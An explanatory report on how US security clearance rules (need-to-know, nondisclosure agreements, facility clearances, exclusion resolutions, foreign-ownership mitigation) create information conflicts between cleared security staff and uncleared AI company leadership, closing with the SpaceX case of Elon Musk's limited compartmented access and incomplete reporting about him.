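# Need-to-know conflicts between cleared security teams and uncleared AI company leadership

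## What a security clearance lets an employee tell an employer

A security clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, many clearance holders work for private companies, but the government still decides who may see the classified information they receive there. A company may have a cleared cell, a small group that receives classified information on its behalf. Its members can know something important about the company's suppliers or products that they cannot legally tell an uncleared chief executive. This increasingly matters to AI companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that foreign spies are targeting the labs, which are recruiting from US intelligence in response, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA.

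In a hypothetical case, the security chief of an AI company learns in a classified briefing that a foreign intelligence service may have compromised a firm that supplies the company's data centers. She recommends dropping the supplier. The chief executive, who has no clearance, says that switching will be expensive and delay a training run, and asks why it is necessary. The security chief is not allowed to share what she learned in the briefing, and she cannot decide for herself to make an exception for her employer. She can point to anything she knows from open sources, and she can ask the agency that briefed her for permission to say more.

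### Levels, eligibility and need-to-know

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, governs the US classification system (White House, *21st Century Government*). The security rules for government contractors are still based on it in the July 2026 eCFR version of the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Officials classify information at three levels according to the harm they would expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

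A clearance satisfies only one of the conditions for access to classified information. An agency must find the person eligible, and the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. Someone can therefore stay eligible for years without seeing any classified information. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) therefore divides the Department of War's eligible people into those with access and those without. Its totals include people who have left their posts but whose eligibility has not lapsed.

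Under the order, need-to-know is "a determination within the executive branch" that a recipient requires a specific secret to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function. Government officials make that determination, so the company with the doubtful supplier cannot decide for itself that its chief executive needs to know. The purpose must be governmental. Running a business well does not count, but an official could reasonably conclude that keeping a foreign intelligence service out of an AI company's data centers does. The order also includes private companies that form part of the nation's critical infrastructure among the bodies with which agencies may share. Even a Top Secret clearance would not entitle the chief executive to the secret without a need-to-know.

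Even if the agency that gave the briefing wants to tell the chief executive, it may need another agency's permission. By default, an agency that receives another agency's secret can pass it on to people who meet the access conditions, but the originating agency can mark a document to require its consent before anyone passes it on. If the warning about the supplier came from an intercepted message, the agency that intercepted it can reserve the decision for itself, and it will weigh the risk to its source against the benefit to a company it may never have dealt with.

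The employer has some say when the company itself performs classified work. A company with a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company itself may receive classified information, shares that information among its cleared employees as the contract requires. But agencies can also give access to any individual they designate, outside the contractor system. The security chief could attend her briefing that way even if her employer had no classified contract, and the company would then have no say in the arrangement.

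A cleared employee who has classified information about a supplier may not hint at it to uncleared executives. The executive order on classified information defines access as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of such information, so a hint clear enough for them to understand is a disclosure. If a newspaper reports the supplier's troubles the next morning, the information remains classified and she still may not confirm it. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to ineligible people to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Concerns about a supplier would rarely qualify, and she could not invoke the exception herself.

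Some secrets are further restricted through compartmented access. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that agencies handle within formal access control systems, and even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to see it. Special access programs (SAPs) are more restricted still. Only a handful of senior officials may create one, normally after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary criteria will not protect it, and the number of people with access should be "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programs, an agency head can limit access within the government's own Information Security Oversight Office to its director. An agency that withholds information from most of the office's staff is unlikely to share it with a technology executive just because he would find it useful.

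### What binds the employee

Before she sees any classified information, the security chief signs a nondisclosure agreement, *Standard Form 312*. She promises never to divulge classified information to anyone unless she has officially verified that the government has authorized the recipient, or has prior written notice that she may. The agreement is between her and the United States, so her employer cannot release her from it. When the Director of National Intelligence revised the form, FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* reported that nearly 5 million people must sign it.

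Breaking the nondisclosure agreement that cleared employees sign can be a crime, and the government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reprints the relevant laws together with the form. Section 793 of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, makes it a crime for someone who lawfully holds national defense information to willfully communicate it to a person not entitled to receive it, with reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 798 sets the same maximum for knowingly and willfully giving an unauthorized person classified information about codes or communications intelligence, but it does not require proof of that belief. Section 794, which allows life imprisonment and in some cases death, covers delivery to a foreign government, so it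 would not apply to a security chief who told her own chief executive.

An employee who tells a loyal American executive a secret in order to protect the company could meet the elements of both ten-year offenses, since neither requires a spy or a bad motive. A prosecution on those facts would be surprising. Administrative punishment seems more likely, and it takes less to trigger, because under the executive order contractors and their employees face sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate disclosure. The sanctions range from a reprimand to loss of access, which usually means losing the job for someone hired to receive classified briefings.

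The cleared employee has lawful ways to object. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or to spare an agency embarrassment. If she believes in good faith that a secret is improperly classified, she can challenge it, with protection from retribution and an appeal to an interagency panel. The nondisclosure agreement also preserves her existing legal routes to Congress and to inspectors general. But these options only let her take the matter to other parts of the government, not to her chief executive, and the supplier contract may well come up for renewal before anyone rules.

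### Egan and the limits of review

A person's ability to contest the loss of a clearance depends largely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Board could review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance.

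The Court held, by five votes to three, that the Board could not review the merits of the denial. The Board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the Navy had followed the procedures and whether a transfer was feasible. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, begins by saying that no one has a "right" to a clearance. Officials grant one only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so they must err on the side of refusal. The Board's ordinary test would instead require the government to prove its case on the balance of the evidence. Blackmun also described the decision as a prediction about future behavior, which could rest on facts that are not the person's fault, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. Courts normally presume that they can review what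 agencies do, but he wrote, in a passage quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, that this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security".

People have since read *Egan* more broadly than it was argued. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the dispute began as a question about what Congress meant in a statute, but the Court strayed into discussing the president's constitutional powers, and executive officials have cited that discussion ever since. There was still recurring confusion over whether a court can intervene if an agency denies a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, such as discrimination, when FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* described a lawsuit on the question.

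Egan worked for the Navy, so the nearest precedent for a private company's security chief is *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), about a contractor's employee who lost his clearance over alleged Communist associations. The Court required proof that the president or Congress had specifically authorized a procedure that denied him the chance to confront his accusers. The dissenters in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (text from Cetient) thought the two decisions hard to reconcile. After *Greene*, President Dwight Eisenhower issued an order that gives contractors' employees a hearing within the executive branch. It is less clear what someone could invoke if an agency briefed them outside any contract.

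All this makes a cleared employee dependent on the government, and her employer cannot offset that. The company can raise her salary or pay her lawyers, but it cannot restore her clearance, and an outside judge probably will not either. If she tells the chief executive about the supplier, she takes a risk for the company's benefit, whereas if he fires her for keeping quiet, she can take her clearance to another firm. The government also keeps checking her after it clears her. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, reported roughly 984,000 industry enrollments in continuous vetting, in which automated record checks flag possible problems as they arise. Contractors complained that an unresolved flag can stop a person from moving to a new program, and that there is no deadline for resolving it. These incentives favor siding with the government in a conflict, though they do not prove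 that cleared staff do so.

### Why AI executives and researchers are hard to clear

A company cannot avoid this problem by having its chief executive apply for a clearance as a precaution, because the executive order requires agencies to establish a need for access before they start the process. Many people at AI companies would also struggle to get a clearance. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the legal research institute LawAI on how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, notes that immigrants make up a large share of the top AI talent in the country. People who are not US citizens are ineligible for clearances, though agencies can sometimes arrange limited access for them.

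An executive who is a U.S. citizen can still be denied a clearance. Foreign contacts and foreign financial interests count against an applicant, which can affect founders with relatives abroad or investors from several countries. Drug use is also an obstacle, including marijuana use, even though most states have legalized marijuana in some form. LawAI's interviewees said some agencies tolerate almost no past use while others overlook use from several years ago, so one agency could reject an executive whom another would clear.

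Then there is the wait. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to ClearanceJobs, an initial clearance for an industry applicant took this long on average:

| Level | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council reports a lower figure for the same quarter, 60 days for the investigation in Top Secret-level cases, down from 157. That number excludes the slowest tenth of cases and all of adjudication, so it does not conflict with the figure above. Compartmented access takes longer. LawAI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with SCI takes at least six months and often a year or more. All official figures warrant some caution, since GAO, Congress's audit office, found that some of the statistics the government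 used to oversee the process in 2024 were inaccurate and incomplete.

An interim clearance, which an agency grants after an initial review, can save several months, but some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use. The agency that runs most background checks is also trying to speed them up with AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported that the software makes very small decisions and brings them to a human. Faster checks would shorten the investigation, but adjudication is the longer stage at both levels in the table above. A chief executive who starts the process on the day of the supplier warning should expect to wait most of a year.

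### Three kinds of secret

The harm to uncleared leaders from not knowing a secret depends on the kind of secret. The supplier case is a threat warning, in which the government has learned of a danger to the company and wants the company to act. The government and the company mostly want the same thing here, and the useful part of the warning, the supplier's name, can often be shared without revealing the source, for example in a tear line, a version of the report with sources and methods removed. The chief executive's difficulty is weighing a known cost against a risk whose size and likelihood nobody will describe to him.

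A secret demand to assist the state is a harder case. An agency wants something from the company, such as access to a customer's messages, and forbids the employees who provide it from telling anyone else. The agency may not want the chief executive to know, because every additional person who knows is a risk and a chief executive is well placed to refuse. The company then does something its leadership has not approved and may have promised customers it would never do.

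A company is partly responsible for the secrecy around its own classified work. Its engineers build or run a system for a government customer, and the people who answer to shareholders for that system cannot see how the customer uses it. They may have agreed to the contract knowing this, but they give up the means to check later whether the work is going well or stays within the limits they set.

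A secret can also change from a warning into a demand. Suppose the agency that warned the security chief about the supplier later asks her to keep buying from it so that the agency can watch the intruders at work. She then has to withdraw her own advice, and she still can't tell the chief executive why.

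## US defense contractors: who must be cleared and who may be shut out

The rules for US defense contractors are meant to prevent the case of the doubtful supplier, in which a security chief knows something she may not tell her chief executive. The person who runs a contractor must hold a clearance before the company receives any classified information. But the rules have several gaps, and most of them could apply to an AI company.

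A company can apply for a facility clearance only if it is sponsored by an agency with classified work to give out or by a contractor that already has a clearance. Five agencies share the job of approving and inspecting cleared companies. The Department of Defense does this for itself and for dozens of other agencies, mainly through its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), formerly the Defense Security Service.

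### The official who has to know

Section 117.7 of the contractor security rule, *Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every cleared company to fill three security posts. The senior management official is in charge, the facility security officer supervises the daily protection of classified information, and the insider threat official runs a program to spot employees who might misuse their access. One person can hold more than one post. All three officials must be US citizens, barring exceptional circumstances, and their clearances must match the company's, so a company cleared for Top Secret needs a senior management official cleared for Top Secret.

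In a cleared company, the security chief from the supplier case would probably be the facility security officer, and the person who appointed her would be the senior management official. He must maintain a system of security controls and "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". He must also make decisions based on classified threat reporting, so he must be allowed to read it. He can delegate work to a subordinate manager, but he remains accountable for that work and for the management of the facility.

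These duties help the security chief justify finding that her boss has a need to know. The contractor rule, as published in the eCFR, lets an authorized holder of classified information decide whether someone else requires it for work essential to a classified contract or program. She can therefore decide that her boss needs a document about a classified contract, and his duty to stay fully informed gives her a good reason to. However, she cannot pass on a document if the agency that wrote it has reserved that decision for itself.

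The duty to act on threat reporting covers the harm that would follow from a loss of classified information. The contractor rules are meant to protect the government's secrets, so they protect a company's own secrets only incidentally. The weights of a commercial AI model, the numbers needed to copy it, are not normally classified. If foreign spies go after the weights through a data center supplier without touching the classified work, the senior management official has no clear duty under this section to act on a warning about it, and no agency has a duty to give him one.

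Once a year, the senior management official certifies in writing that the company has inspected its own security program, corrected any problems and briefed its other key managers on the results. Some of those managers may have no clearance, so their briefing must be unclassified. The rule therefore requires the company to give leaders who cannot see its classified side at least a limited account of it.

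The rule defines the senior management official as an employee with ultimate authority over the facility's operations and the authority to order whatever is needed to protect classified information there. DCSA (2024) told small businesses in a briefing that this is typically the chief executive or president. *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), a Department of Defense manual for officials who process facility clearances, adds that the board normally appoints this person, who reports directly to it. The rule does not name the chief executive, and the words "typically" and "normally" leave room for someone else to hold the post.

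### Shutting an executive out

A cleared company must also list its other key managers, meaning anyone who owns a majority of it or who can influence or decide matters that affect its management or its classified work. For each one, the overseeing agency can require a clearance or let the company exclude the person from classified information.

The company excludes someone through an exclusion resolution, which its board formally adopts in wording the rule prescribes. The board affirms that the person will not need or have access to classified information and can be effectively kept from it. It also affirms that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. A second version, for someone whose clearance is lower than the company's, excludes them only from Secret or Top Secret information.

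The two tests are in tension, because a manager gets onto the list by having influence over the company and is excluded by lacking the kind of influence that could harm its classified work. Some jobs still meet both. According to the Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018), a company can usually exclude its secretary, treasurer and vice presidents, while the chief executive and president typically have the highest day-to-day authority and must hold clearances. The handbook predates the current rule, but the Pentagon was already applying the same condition. A government representative makes the final decision after studying the company's documents, so the board's assurance is not enough.

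Suppose an AI company runs its model on a classified network for the Pentagon. A cleared vice president is the senior management official, and the board proposes to exclude the chief executive. The chief executive decides how many engineers support the government's version of the model. He can also retire that model or have it retrained to behave differently, write a usage policy that forbids something the customer wants, or fire the vice president. Any of these decisions could adversely affect the classified contract, even if he acts in good faith and knows nothing secret, so he fails the test on an ordinary reading of its words.

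The board could make its affirmation true by taking those powers away from him. It could give the vice president a protected budget and sole authority over classified contracts, have her report to the board, and commit the company to supporting the deployed model for the length of the contract. An agency might accept that. But the chief executive would no longer run that part of the company, and his training decisions would still determine what the model is like. This kind of separation is easier to believe at a company that can build a secret radar in a separate plant than at an AI company, which is more likely to sell the government a version of the model it sells to everyone else.

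The rule does not define "adversely affect", so an agency could read it more leniently, as covering work against the government's interests but not the ordinary commercial choices that any supplier makes. A loyal chief executive who only sets budgets and release dates would then pass, but so would nearly every other loyal chief executive, leaving little point in requiring the person in charge to hold a clearance. Still, the agency decides, and one that badly wants a particular model has a reason to be lenient.

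### The chair and the rest of the board

Section 117.9, which sets the conditions for a facility clearance, requires clearances for the three security officials and any other key managers the agency selects, but does not mention the chair of the board. In practice, the chair also needs a clearance, at least where the Pentagon oversees the company. Under the Department of Defense manual, officials must clear the chair at the level of the facility clearance, along with any director who could take over a rotating chair. In 2024, DCSA still listed the chair among those who need a clearance, and said that a company without a chair must clear a majority of its directors.

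The manual binds government officials, not companies, but it affects companies because section 117.9 lets the agency choose which other managers must hold clearances. An agency outside the Pentagon's system, such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the CIA's contractors, could choose differently.

The other directors are usually excluded from access to classified information. The Defense Security Service handbook treats them as typically lacking the kind of authority that would prevent exclusion. Even at a company that follows the rules exactly, the chair and the chief executive might be the only cleared members of a nine-person board, and the other seven would vote on the budget of a program they cannot ask about. One ordinary director probably could not damage a classified contract alone, which may be why the Pentagon is willing to exclude them one at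 a time, but seven certainly could, since they can outvote the two who know what the program does.

### How an uncleared leader can still end up in charge

The simplest way is to name somebody else as senior management official. A company whose founder and chief executive is not a US citizen has little choice but to do this, because such a person can normally get only a limited access authorization. The government grants these in rare cases to non-citizens with skills that a specific contract urgently needs. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and does not cover intelligence information, so it would not let them see a warning that came from an intercepted message.

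The company would instead name a citizen, perhaps its president or chief operating officer, and give that person ultimate authority over the facility. That person may not hold this authority in practice. Officials look for evidence of it in bylaws, ownership records and organization charts, but those documents don't show how much power a founder has because his staff would leave with him.

An AI company could also keep its chief executive uncleared by putting its government business in a separately incorporated subsidiary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), a companion regulation that binds the agencies, allows the overseeing agency to exclude the parent company if the subsidiary will do all the classified work. The parent's chief executive then needs no clearance. This doesn't work for a division or branch office of the same legal entity,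 because the headquarters must have a facility clearance at least as high as the branch's, and the person who runs the headquarters comes under the clearance rule.

The prescribed resolution for a parent company contains the same condition about adversely affecting classified contracts. A parent can cut off its subsidiary's funding or replace its directors, so exclusions of parents should be rare under a strict reading. Yet the Defense Security Service handbook gives a standard procedure for excluding whole chains of parents. This is the best evidence for the lenient reading, because it suggests that officials do not treat ordinary ownership powers as disqualifying.

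A subsidiary would make some model failures harder for an AI company to fix. If the model fails on a classified network and the engineers who trained it work for the parent, the subsidiary cannot give them the classified details unless both companies have facility clearances at the right level. Otherwise, it would have to describe the failure in unclassified terms, which might not be enough for the engineers to fix it.

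A change of leadership can also leave a cleared company with an uncleared chief executive, because he can start work before his clearance is granted. The board can temporarily exclude him from classified information while the government investigates, provided that a cleared employee can carry out his security duties. The board's resolution must affirm that he will not have access. Unlike a permanent exclusion resolution, it does not have to affirm that his position gives him no power to harm classified contracts, which would be false for a new chief executive. The rule sets no time limit, though the agency may. The company's top executive may therefore depend for some months on a subordinate to act on threat reports that he cannot read.

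If a company has an interim facility clearance and the government withdraws the temporary clearance of an official who must have one, the company must remove that official from the post or lose its interim facility clearance. The official cannot appeal the withdrawal. A chief executive in that position could keep his job only if someone else became the senior management official.

A chief executive with a full Top Secret clearance can still be shut out of a compartmented program, because the government approves access to such programs separately. An engineer can be read in to a program while the senior management official is not. That official still has a duty to be fully informed of classified operations, and the rule contains no guidance on how to fulfill it when the government withholds the information. The best-known case is SpaceX, where chief executive Elon Musk had less access than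 some of his staff.

DCSA ordinarily inspects the company, but the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a carve-out that relieves it of overseeing a particular special access program. Someone else in the government still oversees the program, but the company's uncleared directors no longer have even the indirect assurance that DCSA looks at everything.

### The homeland security program

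The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a separate scheme, the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, for companies that need classified warnings but do no classified work. Through it, the government shares classified cybersecurity information with selected employees of firms such as banks and power companies. The program is meant to help companies defend themselves, so it is much closer to the supplier case than a weapons contract is.

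The program requires less of a company than a facility clearance does. Section 117.22 of the contractor rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *DHS CCIPP*, 2020) gives DHS security responsibilities similar to those of a facility security officer. The company names a cleared point of contact, who tracks which employees are eligible and reports to DHS. The company stores no classified documents, so its employees must receive classified information elsewhere or in conversation.

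Under the companion regulation, an "authorized executive official" signs a security agreement with DHS and counts as the senior management official for the program. The general eligibility criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations require each of a company's key managers, including this official, to hold a clearance at the company's level. But the official is defined by having authority to sign the agreement, which a general counsel or a chief information security officer could have. DHS can identify other executives as key managers and require them to hold clearances too. If it does not, the chief executive can stay uncleared while two or three subordinates receive the warnings.

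For AI companies, the larger obstacle is the program's entry requirements. It is open only to companies that have no other contract requiring access to classified information and are not already eligible for such access. An AI company with a classified Pentagon contract therefore cannot join the program that best fits its own security problem, and has to rely on contractor rules written to protect the government's information. A company without such a contract would still have to persuade DHS that it owns or operates critical infrastructure. The official list of critical infrastructure sectors includes information technology but does not list AI separately.

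### Reporting on colleagues and bosses

Section 117.8 requires a cleared company to report to the government adverse information about any employee who is eligible for access to classified information. This includes anything that reflects badly on the employee's integrity or character, or that suggests the employee may be less able to protect secrets. The company must report such information even if the employee has already left, but it may not report rumor or innuendo. *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 federal appeals court decision, protects the company from defamation suits over required reports.

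The rule does not single out superiors or exempt them. A cleared chief executive is an employee with eligibility, so the company has to report him if he runs up gambling debts or hides a foreign business partner. Employees bring such information to the facility security officer, who would then have to send the government a report about the man who appointed her. At an American-owned company, section 117.7 lets him appoint her and gives her no special protection against being replaced.

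The facility security officer also learns about the chief executive from his clearance application. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances, drug use and other matters, which she or a designated colleague reviews before it goes to the government. The reviewer may check only that it is complete, and may not share its contents inside the company or use them for anything else. If the chief executive discloses something the board would want to know, the security officer cannot tell the board. This protects his privacy, but it means another employee holds information that she must keep from the people she works for.

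The duty to report adverse information doesn't cover an uncleared chief executive, since he has no eligibility to lose. But companies must also report efforts by "any individual, regardless of nationality" to obtain unauthorized access to classified information, and that could include him. In the supplier case, the chief executive asks why he should pay to switch suppliers. Asking once is ordinary management. If the security chief explains that the reason is classified and he keeps pressing her, or threatens her job, she may have to consider whether his demands are reportable. Reporting him would be odd when he is trying to decide whether to spend his shareholders' money, and an agency would probably handle it with an informal conversation. But she can't be sure of that, and failing to report could put her own clearance at risk.

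The company itself must promptly send the FBI a written report of any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at its sites, with a copy to the overseeing agency. If classified information gets out, the company must investigate, and its final report must name whoever was primarily responsible and describe the discipline imposed. The company must also report changes of key managers and any talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. Under this last requirement, security staff could have to tell the government about an investment round while its terms are still confidential.

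Employees can also bypass the company and report security problems to federal agency hotlines "without fear of reprisal". The company must tell its staff about these hotlines, though the rule encourages people to try internal channels first. The government can withhold a source's identity from the subject of a report if it has expressly promised to keep that identity confidential. A chief executive may therefore learn that he is under investigation but not which employee reported him.

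A security officer needs management's cooperation and will usually try to settle problems inside the company rather than inform on her bosses. But her legal duties are to the government on the questions where the company's leaders would most expect her loyalty, and an AI company should understand this before it hires its first facility security officer.

### Foreign owners and the directors between

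The most developed arrangements for keeping powerful people away from classified information apply to foreign owners. A US company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power, even if it has not yet used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The company cannot get a facility clearance until the agency has approved arrangements to mitigate the FOCI risk. The main arrangements depend on how much control the owner has.

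| Arrangement | When it may be suitable | Owner's voice in the company | Limits on the company's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has no right to a board seat and too few votes to elect a director | Votes its shares | None specified |
| Security control agreement | The owner may have board seats but does not control the company | Board seats, alongside at least one cleared outside director | None |
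| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Board seats, but never a majority | Extra approval usually needed for the most sensitive categories |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | Approved US citizens vote the shares; the owner may keep a veto over a few major transactions | None |

An AI company whose foreign investor holds a small stake and no board seat might need only a resolution. If the investor had a right to a seat, the agency would probably want a security control agreement. Only a controlling foreign owner would face the heavier arrangements.

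Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a "direct voice" in business management, according to the eCFR text. Its representatives can debate strategy, budgets and senior appointments with the other directors, but they may not see classified information without authorization. This arrangement also means the company needs a national interest determination, a finding that its access serves US national security, before it can receive Top Secret, SCI, special access and certain other highly restricted information. For some of these categories, the agency that controls the information must agree. Under a 2018 statute, some subsidiaries of companies from close allies don't need this determination.

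Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives up almost all control of the company and keeps little more than the financial benefit of owning it. The proxy holders, who are cleared US citizens approved by the government, vote the owner's shares, sit on the board and act independently of the owner. The agreement can require the owner's consent to a few large decisions, such as a merger, a sale of substantial assets or a bankruptcy filing. The owner may therefore have to decide whether to sell a business without ever having been able to examine its most valuable contracts.

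Supplementary plans keep the two companies' daily operations apart. An electronic communications plan separates the subsidiary's networks from the parent's and covers details such as separate email servers. A subsidiary generally cannot share premises with its parent, and the agency must approve any services that one provides to the other.

BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems, does classified work under a special security agreement. The parent receives the profits and can take part in running the business, but ownership gives its executives in London no right to see the subsidiary's classified information. Suppose the subsidiary's cleared directors learn from a classified briefing that a factory needs expensive new security, and vote to pay for it. They can tell the parent the cost, and perhaps that the reason is security, but not what they heard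 in the briefing. The parent is in the same position as the chief executive with the doubtful supplier, except that it agreed to the arrangement in writing beforehand and knows which directors to ask.

The outside directors and proxy holders must be US citizens and residents with no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and they need clearances at the company's level. Together with any cleared company officers on the board, they form a government security committee, a permanent board committee that oversees the protection of classified information. The facility security officer is the committee's principal adviser and works under its authority. Management can appoint or replace her only with the agreement of the committee's chair, a protection that her counterpart at an American-owned company lacks. She can also discuss classified information with the committee's directors, at least when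 they are cleared for it and need to know it. A US-owned AI company could voluntarily set up something similar, but the government would still have to clear the committee's members.

The Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) describes what the government expects from these directors. They owe the usual duties to the company and its shareholders, including the foreign one, and have a continuing duty to see that the company protects what the government has entrusted to it. They must "be prepared to serve multiple masters". The agency wanted them to contact it proactively about problems, including concerns about the foreign shareholder. It also expected to reject candidates who already sat on more than three other boards, because the work takes more time than an ordinary directorship.

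According to the paper, a board made up entirely of security experts might enforce the agreement strictly while the business fails, in which case the owner would lose its investment and the government would lose its supplier. A board of business executives might make a great deal of money but let secrets leak. The agency therefore wanted a mix of skills and intended to judge each nominee by what they would add to the board as a whole.

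The contractor rule does not establish which of a director's duties takes priority when they conflict. ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide by a firm that advises contractors, calls the duty to insulate the company from foreign influence the point of friction with the rest of the board. The Defense Security Service paper tells boards to reconcile the owner's financial interests with national security but does not explain what to do if they cannot.

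The government's remedies give directors a strong reason to side with it over a foreign owner. Once a company is under foreign influence, the rule makes protecting classified information the agency's primary consideration. The agency can revoke the company's facility clearance or invalidate it, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts. Under the 2018 paper, the government could also withdraw its approval of an individual director after notifying the director, the company and the owner and giving them a chance to respond. A foreign owner has no comparable way to make a director put its interests first. Siding with the government may disappoint the owner, but if a director sides with the owner instead, the director can lose the seat and the company can lose its classified business. Most directors would find that choice easy, and the owner will often be unable to find out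 whether they chose well.

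## SpaceX: a chief executive with less access than some of his staff

Elon Musk has a Top Secret clearance and runs SpaceX, which launches most of the US government's larger national security satellites. In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that his clearance did not let him see all of SpaceX's work. More than 400 employees had access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which he lacked, according to extracts from the report in Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Isn't Allowed To Know About SpaceX's Spy Satellites*. He could not enter facilities where his staff developed classified projects, and he typically did not know what classified payloads his rockets carried, according to Xataka On's summary of the Journal's findings, *Elon Musk Is Reportedly Not Allowed to Attend Some Meetings at SpaceX*.

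This arrangement broke no rule, because the person in charge of a cleared contractor must have a clearance as high as the company's but does not need compartmented access.

### Why SpaceX did not ask for more

SpaceX's lawyers advised senior executives not to seek greater access for Musk, according to passages of the Journal's report quoted in Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance* (2024). An application would have meant answering questions about his contacts with foreign nationals and his drug use. The lawyers began studying the risks after the Journal reported in June 2023 that he used ketamine. They and the executives concluded that the government might refuse the request or, worse, revoke his existing clearance.

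Losing that clearance would have been serious for SpaceX as well as for Musk. He is chief executive and chairman, posts that normally require a clearance, so he would probably have had to hand formal responsibility for classified work to someone else. SpaceX could evidently do the compartmented work without him, so the lawyers had good reason not to risk the clearance the company did need him to hold.

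They also discussed scenarios in which Musk might inadvertently disclose secrets to foreign officials he regularly spoke to. This suggests some people at SpaceX thought keeping information from their chief executive might be good for security, much as a government official would.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews*, also from December 2024, reports that the Air Force denied Musk access to special access programs (SAPs) around August 2023, according to four people who knew of the decision. A Pentagon official attributed the denial to his extensive contacts with foreign officials, his foreign investments and a "lack of explanation" for some of the contacts. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said that a denial did not necessarily mean that someone was a security risk, because access to such programs depends strictly on need-to-know. The two newspapers'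 accounts are compatible because SCI and SAPs have separate approval systems. The denial may have shown the lawyers what to expect from another application, but it isn't clear whether it came before their advice.

Musk's ordinary clearance had already been difficult to get. He held a Secret clearance until about 2018, when SpaceX applied for a Top Secret one. The government took more than two years to approve it, over twice the average time. Concerns included his smoking marijuana on a video podcast during that period and his business interests in China, where his company Tesla has a factory.

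### Security staff between Musk and the Pentagon

Clearance holders must keep the government informed of matters such as foreign travel and drug use, including prescribed drugs. At SpaceX, a team of employees handles these reports for the whole company, including Musk. The Air Force pays SpaceX to hire such staff as part of its classified contracts. But they work for SpaceX, and until 2024 Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired Air Force general and one of Musk's top lieutenants, oversaw their team. The team therefore had to report to the government on Musk, who could have any of them fired.

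The Times' sources said the reports on Musk had been incomplete since at least 2021. His private security guards told SpaceX about some of his activities, and SpaceX passed the information on, but the reports often left out what he had discussed in meetings and omitted some meetings altogether. When employees asked whether to report things that Musk had posted on X or that the press had covered, senior managers sometimes told them not to, often without giving a reason. The Times could not establish whether Musk had told the company to withhold anything.

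The staff grudgingly let Musk disregard many of the procedures for years, rather than insist on full reports, because they did not want to lose their jobs. Their careers as cleared workers also depended on keeping the government's trust, but SpaceX could fire them at once, and any government penalty for an incomplete report was distant and uncertain. The case suggests that the government has little hold over cleared staff if it does not enforce its own rules against their employer.

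The dispute grew in 2024, when SpaceX hired Daniel Collins, a former Defense Department official, to help run the team. According to the Times' sources, Collins let some executives without the proper clearance into classified meetings and discouraged staff from reporting violations, including Musk's. Some employees complained to the Defense Department's inspector general and other agencies, and the company fired some of them or forced them out.

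Cody Miller, an Army veteran who worked on clearances at SpaceX, emailed senior executives on November 2, 2024, accusing them of choosing which government rules to follow. Human resources called him the same day and pushed him to leave, and he agreed to resign.

By then the inspector general had opened a review. The Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence office each began their own that November, after questions from Senator Jeanne Shaheen and another lawmaker. In a letter to the inspector general, Shaheen's office argued that any clearance holder's communications with Russian officials could put US security at risk, and that SpaceX was deeply involved in military and intelligence space programs.

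The evidence for this account is good but one-sided. The Times relied mainly on anonymous sources, though it also had internal documents and saw a copy of Miller's email. Collins and Musk did not respond before publication, and Musk later blamed "deep state traitors". No federal agency had accused him of disclosing classified material.

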